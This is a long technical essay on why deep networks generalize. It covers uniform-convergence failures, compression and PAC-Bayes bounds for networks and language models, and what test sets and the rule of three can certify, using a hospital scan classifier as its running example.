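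These results do not contradict the classical theorems. The experiment also does not rule out a bound that depends on the labels or the trained weights, because these differ between the two runs. However, nobody can compute such a bound before training.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

Several groups developed bounds of this kind over the next few years. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published one in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues soon published a similar one. Both use the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Small changes to the weights rarely change an answer with a large margin, so their precise values matter less and the network is in a sense simpler than its parameter count suggests.

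Leaving out logarithmic factors, the version by Neyshabur and colleagues limits the true error to the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, plus a constant times

$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{w}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\; s_1 s_2\cdots s_d\;\sqrt{(r_1/s_1)^2+\dots+(r_d/s_d)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $B$ bounds the size of the inputs, and the network has $d$ layers of $w$ neurons. For layer $k$, $s_k$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and $r_k$ is how far training has moved its weights from their random starting values. Researchers hoped that networks trained on real labels would have large margins and modest weights.

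Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined how these bounds change as the amount of data grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped once 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. However, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the stretching factors grew in proportion to $n$. These increases more than cancelled the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator, so the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the test error by more than half but made the bounds nearly five times larger.

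A bound that rises with more data is worse than one that is only too large. The vacuous bound of 1,665 points at least shrinks as the hospital adds scans, so the hospital might still use it to compare plans. A hospital relying on a bound that rises with every added scan would collect less data. Nagarajan and Kolter saw the bounds rise when they updated the weights after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches. But the networks' actual error fell with more data whatever the batch size, so they suspected a flaw in uniform convergence, the technique behind all these bounds.

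### An example in which uniform convergence fails

They confirmed the suspicion with an example simple enough to work out by hand. Each input is labeled $+1$ or $-1$ and has a short part that carries a signal and a long part of random noise, with far more noise values than there are training examples. The learner is a linear rule, like the hospital's scoring rule, whose weights all start at zero. It takes one gradient step, which amounts to multiplying each training input by its label and adding up the results. The weights then contain the signal, which is the same in every example, and a mixture of all the training noise.

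With the settings that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the two parts contribute the following amounts to the score, where a positive total means a right answer:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | +4 | close to 0 | right |
| Training input | +4 | about +32 | right |
| Training input with its noise reversed | +4 | about −32 | wrong |

The rule gets every training input right. It also gets nearly all new inputs right, because their fresh noise is almost unrelated to the noise in the weights. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the rule get every example wrong.

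The mirrored training set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform-convergence bound may ignore a share $\delta$ of possible training sets as unlucky, but on all the others it has to hold for every rule that training could have produced from any of them. If $\delta$ is at most one quarter, at least half of the probability falls on sets that remain together with their mirror images. In at least one of these pairs, the rule learned from the original has a true error near 0 but is wrong on the entire mirrored set. The bound must cover this difference, so it has to be almost 100 percentage points, while the actual gap between training error and true error is close to zero.

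The theorem shows that, given enough noise values, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, yet the best possible uniform-convergence bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This remains true after discarding every rule that training would never return, and even every rule with a true error above $\varepsilon$. After the random-label experiment, theorists could still hope to get a useful bound by shrinking the class to the rules that training actually uses. In this example, no amount of shrinking produces one.

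Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether something similar happens in a neural network by placing two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons on between about 4,000 and 65,000 of these points. Its test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training points $n$ grew. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were 60,000. Pictures showed that its decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres but bulged away from each training point, far enough to put the nearest point on the other sphere on the wrong side.

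Since the moved points again have the same distribution as a fresh sample, uniform convergence fails here for the same reason, although the decisive step is now measured rather than proved. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries whose large-scale simplicity makes the networks accurate, but whose tiny irregularities around the training data make the bounds fail. They did not prove this for networks trained on real images.

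The result is also limited to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. In the mirrored set, the error on the sample is high and the true error is low, a difference that would not worry the hospital. The argument might not apply to a bound on the harmful direction alone, where true error exceeds training error, but the usual techniques do not provide one. Even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the average error of a randomised rule and are normally one-sided, are nearly vacuous in these examples. The result does not rule out entirely different techniques, or uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Deleting the noise weights from the linear rule leaves a rule with a good bound, but that bound does not carry over to the rule that training produced.

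The result also does not contradict the main theorem of learning theory, that a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about success on all distributions, while the puzzle of deep learning is about a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) likewise calls learnability a strict notion, since an algorithm can fail to satisfy it and still generalize well on simple distributions. The classical bounds are so large because they must cover every distribution, whereas the hospital only needs its network to work on scans.

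### No guarantee that training finds a good network

The comparison with the best rule in the class also assumed that training finds the rule with the lowest training error, which gradient descent does not guarantee for deep networks. So even with a perfect bound on the gap, the hospital could not tell from a disappointing training error whether the class contained a better network.

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that training cannot, in general, be guaranteed to reach the lowest true error a network could achieve. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any size, a family of activation functions that includes ReLU, and most popular variants of gradient descent. With positive probability, the true error stays above that minimum however long training continues.

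The proof relies on inactive neurons. The random starting weights may make a ReLU neuron's sum negative for every possible input. The neuron's output is then always zero, and tiny changes to its weights have no effect, so gradient descent never changes them. If this happens to a whole layer, the network gives every patient the same score, however long it is trained.

How much this failure matters depends on how likely it is, and the general theorem doesn't give a probability. Do and colleagues call its conclusion "rather weak" for this reason. If each neuron in a layer of 100 independently had a 1 percent chance of starting out inactive, the whole layer would start out inactive with probability $10^{-200}$, which is too small to matter to a hospital. They also prove that the probability approaches 1 for networks that are extremely deep relative to their width. An engineer who encountered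 this failure would notice that the training error had stopped falling and could start again with new random weights. A network that misses the optimum may also still be very good.

Trained networks are often unstable, which means that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove that for some classification tasks, every sufficiently accurate network of a given architecture (a fixed number of layers and of neurons in each) is unstable. Some network of that architecture classifies all the training and validation examples correctly, but an arbitrarily small change to only two of the numbers in an input is enough to make it fail. A network that is both accurate and stable exists for the same data, but its size has to depend on the data, so training with a fixed architecture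 cannot find it. More training examples do not solve the problem. They also describe networks that provably come close to minimising a standard cost function but that no algorithm can compute with a probability above one half.

Bastounis and colleagues read their theorem as explaining why years of research have not made deep learning stable, which seems to claim more than the theorem supports. It proves that there are infinitely many such tasks, but not that reading scans is one of them. The amount of data it requires also grows very quickly with depth. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it requires about 1,000 examples times an unspecified constant. For ten such layers, it requires about $10^{30}$ times that constant, far more than anyone will ever collect. The instability of real networks is well documented, but the theorem does not establish its cause in deep networks trained on realistic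 amounts of data.

Instability also doesn't necessarily raise the true error. The altered inputs may be so improbable that they never appear among ordinary patients, much like the bulges in the two-sphere experiment. They become a danger if someone tampers with the scans, or if a new scanner shifts the images slightly. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, both 2025 papers rule out a guarantee that would hold for every task, but leave open how often training gives poor results on the tasks people care about.

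### The dispute over theory in 2026

By 2026, the weakness of the classical bounds was no longer controversial. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a uniform-convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. Researchers disagreed about what should replace such bounds and whether a useful replacement would be found.

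Simon, Kunin and colleagues made the most ambitious proposal in April 2026, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They concede that engineers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they see the beginnings of a physics-like theory, which they call "learning mechanics". Like the mechanics of gases, it would describe overall quantities and ignore most of the detail. Their evidence includes exact solutions for the training of simplified networks, calculations for networks of infinite width, and regularities that recur across very different systems. They are optimistic partly because a network's builders can record every weight at every step, and they see complexity as the obstacle.

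The programme aims for accurate predictions of the average case rather than rigorous limits on the worst case. A forecast on the first day that networks of this kind typically reach an error of 3 percent on such data would be far more useful to the hospital than a guarantee of at most 1,665 points, but it would be a weaker kind of statement. A valid bound fails only if the hospital has an unlucky sample, and the hospital knows in advance how rarely that happens. A forecast can also fail because the hospital's data are unusual, and it includes no estimate of how often to expect that. A theory of overall quantities also shares a weakness with the true error, since 50 sick patients among 10,000 hardly affect either.

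Simon and colleagues list tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals they have not yet achieved. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher working within the programme, discusses their ten open problems. One is what a theory of natural data would look like, and another is whether theory can predict how quickly error falls as models and datasets grow. An assessment before data collection would need answers to these two problems most, but the researcher has not yet found a satisfying theory of data.

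LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, was more sceptical. In *Quick Paper Review*, he found the case that there will be some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. The best practical result was μP, a set of rules for choosing training settings that lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a larger one. He argued that one could find even these rules by experiment or with a toy model. He added that learning mechanics does not try to work out what any particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

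Three days later he partly changed his mind. After reading more of the older literature, he wrote in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that μP, which he had taken for the isolated work of one gifted person, had grown out of a continuous line of research whose predictions experiments later confirmed. But he still considered the results of 2016 and 2019 "genuinely damning" for the older approaches to learning guarantees, and he knew of nothing in the newer work on very wide networks that addressed the puzzles those results had raised. The research he credited is therefore more useful for choosing a learning rate than for estimating a hospital's risk.

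In the discussion under his review, one commenter took the poor record of existing theory as a sign that the explanation for generalization lies in the structure of the data. LawrenceC replied that the learning method matters too, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data. He agreed, though, that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must refer to the data, or at least to what the network has to learn. So the number of parameters and scans is not enough for a useful forecast. The hospital would also have to know something about how the condition appears in scans, and before it has collected any, it can learn that only from its radiologists.

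## Bounds computed after a network has been trained

Once the hospital has trained its network of a million parameters, it can examine that one network instead of all the networks it might have ended up with. The network may be simpler than its parameter count suggests. Many weights may be close to zero, or may work just as well after coarse rounding, so that the network fits into a much smaller file. With a small change, the classical counting argument can use this smaller size to give a better bound.

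### A price for every bit

The finite-class bound allows a total probability $\delta$ that some rule is misleading and in effect divides it equally, so each rule gets a share of $\delta/|H|$. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing any scans, the hospital can give each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allot it the share $\delta P(h)$. Theorists call these weights a prior. For a single fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ to $e^{-2nt^2}$. The hospital sets this equal to the rule's share and solves for $t$. Since the shares add up to at most $\delta$, every rule satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

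$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. The class can be infinite, provided its rules can be listed one after another. Wilson (2025) gives this proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and points out that the prior need not be true or be used in training. A badly chosen prior only loosens the bound, but the hospital must choose the prior before looking at the scans.

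A natural choice is to favour rules with short descriptions. The hospital fixes a file format in advance and gives a network whose file takes up $C$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$. Marking where the file ends costs a little extra, so Wilson uses

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\;\le\;C\ln 2+2\ln C.$$

Suppose the hospital's network compresses to 1,000 bits. The two terms are then about 693 and 14, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ at 95 percent confidence is about 3. Dividing the sum of all three by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.19, so the true error of the compressed network exceeds its training error by at most about 19 percentage points. The class still contains $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ networks, but nearly all of them have negligible weight.

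| Size of the compressed network | Largest gap, all patients (10,000 scans) | Largest gap, sick patients only (50 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6.4 points | 90 points |
| 1,000 bits | 19 points | 266 points |
| 10,000 bits | 59 points | 834 points |
| 28,800 bits | 100 points | 1,414 points |
| 8 million bits (no compression) | 1,665 points | 23,548 points |

The hospital has to shrink its one-megabyte network to less than 3.6 kilobytes to get any bound. For a gap of 5 points, the network would have to fit into 56 bits, the size of seven letters of plain text. Even a network that took up no bits would leave a gap of 1.2 points, more than twice what missing every sick patient adds to the average error. In the last column, the error is the share of sick patients the network misses, and the results there show that compression does little for the cases the doctors care about most.

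The Kolmogorov complexity of a network is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute this length in general, but an upper limit is enough for the bound, and the size of any actual file that stores the network gives one. An inefficient file format loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

Compressed size also distinguishes real labels from random ones, which Rademacher complexity could not do. A network that reproduces 10,000 coin tosses has to contain them in some form, and hardly any sequence of 10,000 tosses can be compressed to much less than 10,000 bits. For such a network, the bound is about 59 points or more, and the actual gap would be about 50. Real labels may follow a pattern that takes far fewer bits to store, but the hospital can find out only by training a network and compressing it.

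### Choosing a network partly at random

PAC-Bayes, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extends the idea to a distribution $Q$ over networks. The hospital decides on $Q$ after training and draws a network from it whenever it needs an answer. In a standard form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use in *Bound to Disagree*, the average true error of the drawn networks exceeds their average training error by at most

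$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. Suppose the 1,000-bit network works equally well when coin tosses decide 300 of its bits. $Q$ then spreads evenly over $2^{300}$ networks, each with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, and the divergence is $700\ln 2$, or about 485, instead of 693. The largest gap falls from 19 points to about 16, because the 300 bits that make no difference no longer add to the divergence.

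Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes also applies to a single network, despite its reputation for applying only to such randomised networks, because $Q$ may put all its weight on one network. The divergence is then $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the resulting bound is almost the same as the countable-hypothesis bound.

### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks with many more parameters than training examples. Wilson recounts that the bounds were non-vacuous for handwritten digits with true labels but vacuous when the labels were noisy. A year later, Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to ImageNet by compressing the networks.

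Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed them much further in 2022. They let training move the weights only along a small number of directions fixed in advance, then rounded the distances moved and encoded them compactly. They showed with 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR10. This bound is respectable, but the ordinary network that Bazinet and colleagues trained on the same dataset misclassified only 5.8 percent of test images.

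Language models were harder to bound because they predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so tokens are not independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues first treated whole documents as the examples, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the token that actually comes next a probability close to zero. The team solved this by smoothing, which means mixing every prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. Their bounds were non-vacuous but required compressing the model by a factor of more than 100. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that such compression "cripples model performance".

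Lotfi's group later found a way to count single tokens, and Finzi and colleagues tightened the result. For a model with $N$ parameters, rounded to $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, their bound is

$$\text{true loss}\le\text{training loss}+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{rounding loss},\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

Here $C$ is the size of the model per token of training text, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They illustrate the bound with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a given computing budget. They round $C$ to 1/9 and express the loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

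| Term | What it pays for | Size in nats per token | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | The size of the model | 1.22 | Before training |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | Smoothing | 0.47 | Before training |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | Variation in the loss | 0.03 | After training |
| Rounding loss | Damage from using only 3 bits per parameter | 0.10 | After training |

The terms add up to about 1.8 nats, so with a training loss near 2, the true loss is at most about 3.8. This is far below the loss of nearly 11 from random guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a loss of 3.8 and 1 in 50,000 for a random guess.

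Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound at 99 percent confidence on Pythia, a family of models with published weights and training data, and found that it improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked properly after the rounding.

The language model has fewer parameters than training tokens, so the old method of counting all possible models is nearly enough, which is why the two largest terms of the bound are known before training. At 3 bits per parameter, the language model in the example comes to 0.15 bits per training token, and the hospital's network comes to 800 bits per scan. The hospital would therefore have to compress its network heavily, whereas rounding the parameters is enough for the language model.

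The bound covers the rounded and smoothed model, and it uses "true loss" in an unusual sense, to mean the expected loss if each token of the training text were redrawn with everything before it kept the same. The contexts are therefore still those the model trained on. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that a model which does well in this sense will also do well on entirely new texts, but concede that this step is not yet fully understood.

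### Fine-tuning and prompts

Most hospitals would probably adapt a published base model rather than train a large model from scratch. The bound then requires a description of only the changes they made. The base model's billions of parameters add nothing to the bound if its makers fixed them without using the examples from which the bound is computed.

Zhu, Alur and Kang applied this idea in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and correct attempts are made more likely. Starting from a base model with 4 billion parameters, they first trained a teacher without regard to size, since the bound depends only on the final model. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five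 values. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy, and the change to the base model took up about 14,800 times less space.

With 95 percent confidence, the student's true accuracy was at most 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the base model in all four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. An organisation could obtain such a guarantee after training and before using the model. But the smallest of the four datasets contained 439,000 tasks. In three of the areas, the size of the change alone accounted for 7 to 8 points of the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy, and this part of the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. With the hospital's 10,000 examples, the same change would account for about 50 points.

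The guarantee applies to the student, not to the more accurate teacher. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model with even the smallest version of the teacher's standard method, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding. They also note that the bounds fail if the tasks in use differ from those in training, and that nobody has shown much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy. The theorem would also not apply if the base model's makers had trained it on the mathematics problems, because the prior would then depend on the data. They could have done so, since some of the problems had been public since 2024 and the base model appeared in February 2026.

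Adapting a model by rewording its instructions takes even fewer bits. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a good prompt for a language model that classified online comments as hate speech or not. Their prior gave each prompt the probability that a language model assigns to its wording. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" took only about 25 bits and had a training error of 13.1 percent and a test error of 11.2 percent. A much longer prompt, found by searching for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7 percent) but a higher test error (14.1 percent).

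For the short prompt, with 160 labelled comments, Madras and colleagues report an upper limit of 46.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. This is only slightly below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin, and it may be too favourable. Their formula as printed gives about 61 percent for the same inputs, and it gives 46.8 only if a factor of 2 is left out of its last term. A short description is therefore not enough to produce a useful limit when there are very few examples.

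### The network in the bound and the network in use

If the hospital's doctors use the original network, a bound on a compressed version is of limited help. Bazinet and colleagues bridge the gap by comparing the two networks. The original can be wrong only where the compressed one is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$\text{true error (original)}\le\text{true error (compressed)}+\text{rate of disagreement}.$$

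To estimate the last term, the hospital needs fresh scans but no radiologist to label them. The compressed network also need not be derived from the original. It can be any network that has a good bound of its own and usually gives the same answers. These are the results at 99 percent confidence, with an older kind of bound based on the size of the weights for comparison:

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR10) |
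|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit for the compressed network | 2.5% | 20.2% |
| Upper limit for the original network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Upper limit for the original from its weights | about 300 million % | about $4\times10^{21}$ % |

The new bound is much tighter than the older one, but on photographs the limit is still six times the measured error. Compression also contributed less than it appears to in the table. The compressed part of the CIFAR10 network took only about 240 bits because Bazinet and colleagues had first trained the network on half of the training images, and the bound takes the result of that stage as given. Training on the remaining images improved the network only marginally, if at all. In effect, they had largely finished the network and then tested it on new images. Their tightest limits, 1.8 percent for digits and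 17.4 percent for photographs, came from a second network of the same design as the original, which they trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Those limits include no penalty for the network's size.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also leave the original model unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound grows with the number of features that occur in ordinary text rather than with the number of parameters. On held-out text, GPT-2 Small had a loss of about 7.4 bits per token, and the bound put its true loss at no more than 14.8, slightly below the 15.6 of random guessing.

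This is a weak result for data not used in training. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would give a tighter bound. With their 70,000 text samples, it would add less than 0.1 bit to the measured loss. They defend their method as an explanation of why the model generalizes. But 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary occurred in ordinary text, so the penalty is practically the same as for the whole dictionary, and it is hard to see how sparsity explains the result.

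### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson draws a much larger conclusion from bounds of this kind: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that a method can generalize even with an enormous class of rules, as long as it prefers simple ones. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and he thinks it was a mistake to believe that the class had to be small.

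Wilson's main example is a polynomial with powers of $x$ up to 150 and a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. When fitted to points along a simple curve, it uses mostly low powers and predicts new points well, but it can also fit every point of pure noise by using the high powers. The same behaviour seemed puzzling in the random-label experiment, yet polynomials are well understood. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, to reproduce a version of that experiment in which only some of the CIFAR10 labels are wrong.

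Wilson treats double descent similarly. As a model gets more parameters, its test error may fall, then rise, and then fall again, although classical theory suggested that it would keep rising. Researchers had described this as early as 1989, and Wilson reproduces it with a linear model. He argues that once many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, adding more parameters increases the share of "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights have little effect. The weights of a flat solution can be rounded coarsely, so the solution has a short description. Other researchers drew weights at random until the training error was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Wilson infers that the details of gradient descent are not essential to good generalization.

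He seems to be right on the narrower question. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which these large networks are simple. Compressed size is such a measure, and it differs between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones. The theorems behind it are decades old, although researchers did not compute useful values for large networks until much later.

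The objection that the bounds cover only a crippled substitute for the original network is harder to dismiss. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models do not depend on extreme compression. The student networks of Zhu and colleagues partly support him. But in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, the compressed CIFAR10 network had a test error of 15 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the original. Wilson also co-wrote the paper that contains the remark about crippled performance. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, too, the good bound covered only a trimmed version of the rule.

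The theory also does not explain why trained networks are so compressible. Wilson says that researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how scale produces the preference for simple solutions. Finzi and colleagues admit that their analysis of training curves shows that the information in a model is limited, but not why. The old theorems thus explain why a compressible network with a low training error generalizes, but they do not predict that training will produce one.

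### The bound on the first day

This missing prediction matters more for the hospital's plans than the dispute over textbooks. On the first day, the hospital can promise only that the network's true error will be at most 19 percent if the trained network makes no mistakes on the training scans and fits into 1,000 bits. Experience with similar networks may suggest how likely it is to meet both conditions, but that forecast would not be guaranteed.

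The hospital could instead decide in advance to accept only networks of at most 1,000 bits. The gap of 19 points would then be certain from the start, as the smaller gap was for the scoring rule. The training error would be uncertain instead, because nobody could tell beforehand whether such a small network can read scans.

The hospital learns both numbers only after it has paid for the labels and trained the network. It can still decide not to use the network, but it can't recover the money. By then it also has 2,000 test scans that were not used in training, and with these it can bound the gap between test error and true error at under 3 percentage points without any compression.

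## What testing can certify

The 2,000 test scans let the hospital avoid most of the difficulties with learning guarantees. A bound computed from the training scans has to allow for training having chosen the network because it did well on them. Nobody used the test scans to choose anything, so the hospital can treat the finished network as a single rule fixed in advance, and the number of parameters doesn't affect the calculation. The best reply to worries about the missing theorems is that the hospital can measure whether a network generalizes without knowing why.

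### A bound that ignores the network's size

For a single fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality needs no union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ test scans,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{test error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, a test on 2,000 scans gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. The margin is the same for the scoring rule with 20 weights and for a network with a billion parameters. In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) state this as a formal proposition that holds whatever the network's capacity or Rademacher complexity. They suspect it partly explains why deep learning works, since engineers try many designs and keep those with a low error on held-out data. Random labels don't undermine this guarantee either, because a test would have revealed the high error of the networks that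 Zhang and colleagues trained on them.

The hospital can calculate the margin on the first day, because it depends only on the number of test scans and the confidence level. But the hospital has to add the margin to the test error, which it learns only after labelling the scans, training the network and running the test.

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but wasteful when errors are rare, because it allows for the larger chance fluctuations of an error rate near 50 percent. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution. If the network makes $k$ mistakes on $n$ scans, the upper limit is the error rate $p$ at which so few mistakes would have a probability of only $\delta$:

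$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

For 20 mistakes in 2,000 scans, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to 3.7 percent and the exact method to about 1.45 percent.

### Ten sick patients

The useless network that answers "clear" to every scan would make about 10 mistakes on the test set, and the exact method would correctly certify, with 95 percent confidence, that its true error is below 0.85 percent.

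The hospital therefore needs a separate limit for the miss rate, the share of sick patients whose scans the network labels clear. Suppose the network finds the condition in all ten of the test scans that show it. If its miss rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is 26 percent. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is therefore 26 percent, so the hospital cannot rule out that the network misses one sick patient in four. With a single miss among the ten, the limit rises to 39 percent. The number of sick patients in the test set also depends on chance. With no misses, the limit would be 53 percent for 4 sick patients and 17 percent for 16.

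| Sick patients tested, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate | Random scans that contain about that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 11,800 |
| 299 | 1% | 59,800 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 599,000 |

To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the hospital would need about 60,000 test scans, six times as many as it has for training. To have a good chance of passing, the network would also need a true miss rate well below 1 percent. A network with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 sick patients in the test, and even one with a miss rate of 0.1 percent fails about one time in four. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need 473 sick patients.

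The hospital could take the 299 sick patients from its archive and from other hospitals, which is much cheaper than labeling 60,000 scans to find them. The limit would then hold for the kind of patient in the archive, which contains only patients whose condition somebody noticed, so the cases that are hardest to see are likely to be missing. The unusual form that affects one sick patient in 25 would also still be a problem, because only about 12 of the 299 would have it. Certifying a miss rate below 1 percent for that form alone would take some 7,500 sick patients, or 1.5 million random scans.

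### The rule of three and very high reliability

The table follows what statisticians call the rule of three. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit for the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many failure-free trials, unless the analysis uses information beyond the trial results.

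Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for these systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

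Butler and Finelli also examined a possible solution, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions check each other. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can check each version's failure rate in a reasonable time, but they cannot check that the failures are independent, because the evidence against it would be joint failures, which are too rare to observe. Separately written programs may well fail on the same difficult inputs, and so may two networks trained on the same scans.

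Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The hospital is in this position if it considered every miss rate equally likely before the test. After the network finds ten sick patients out of ten, the probability that it will also find the next ten is 11/21, or 52 percent. Littlewood and Strigini also examine other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, and find none strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

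Driverless cars are the best-known modern case. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. If their death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, and that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

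The fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had passed 20 million miles of road testing by 2020, and by September 2025 it reported 127 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to detect a large improvement in injuries, because human drivers would injure about 97 people over that distance at the national rates in Fortune's report. Researchers at Waymo compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same areas, and reported in 2025 that crashes with injuries were significantly rarer. There is still little evidence about deaths. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so cars that were exactly as deadly would have a one in four chance of causing none.

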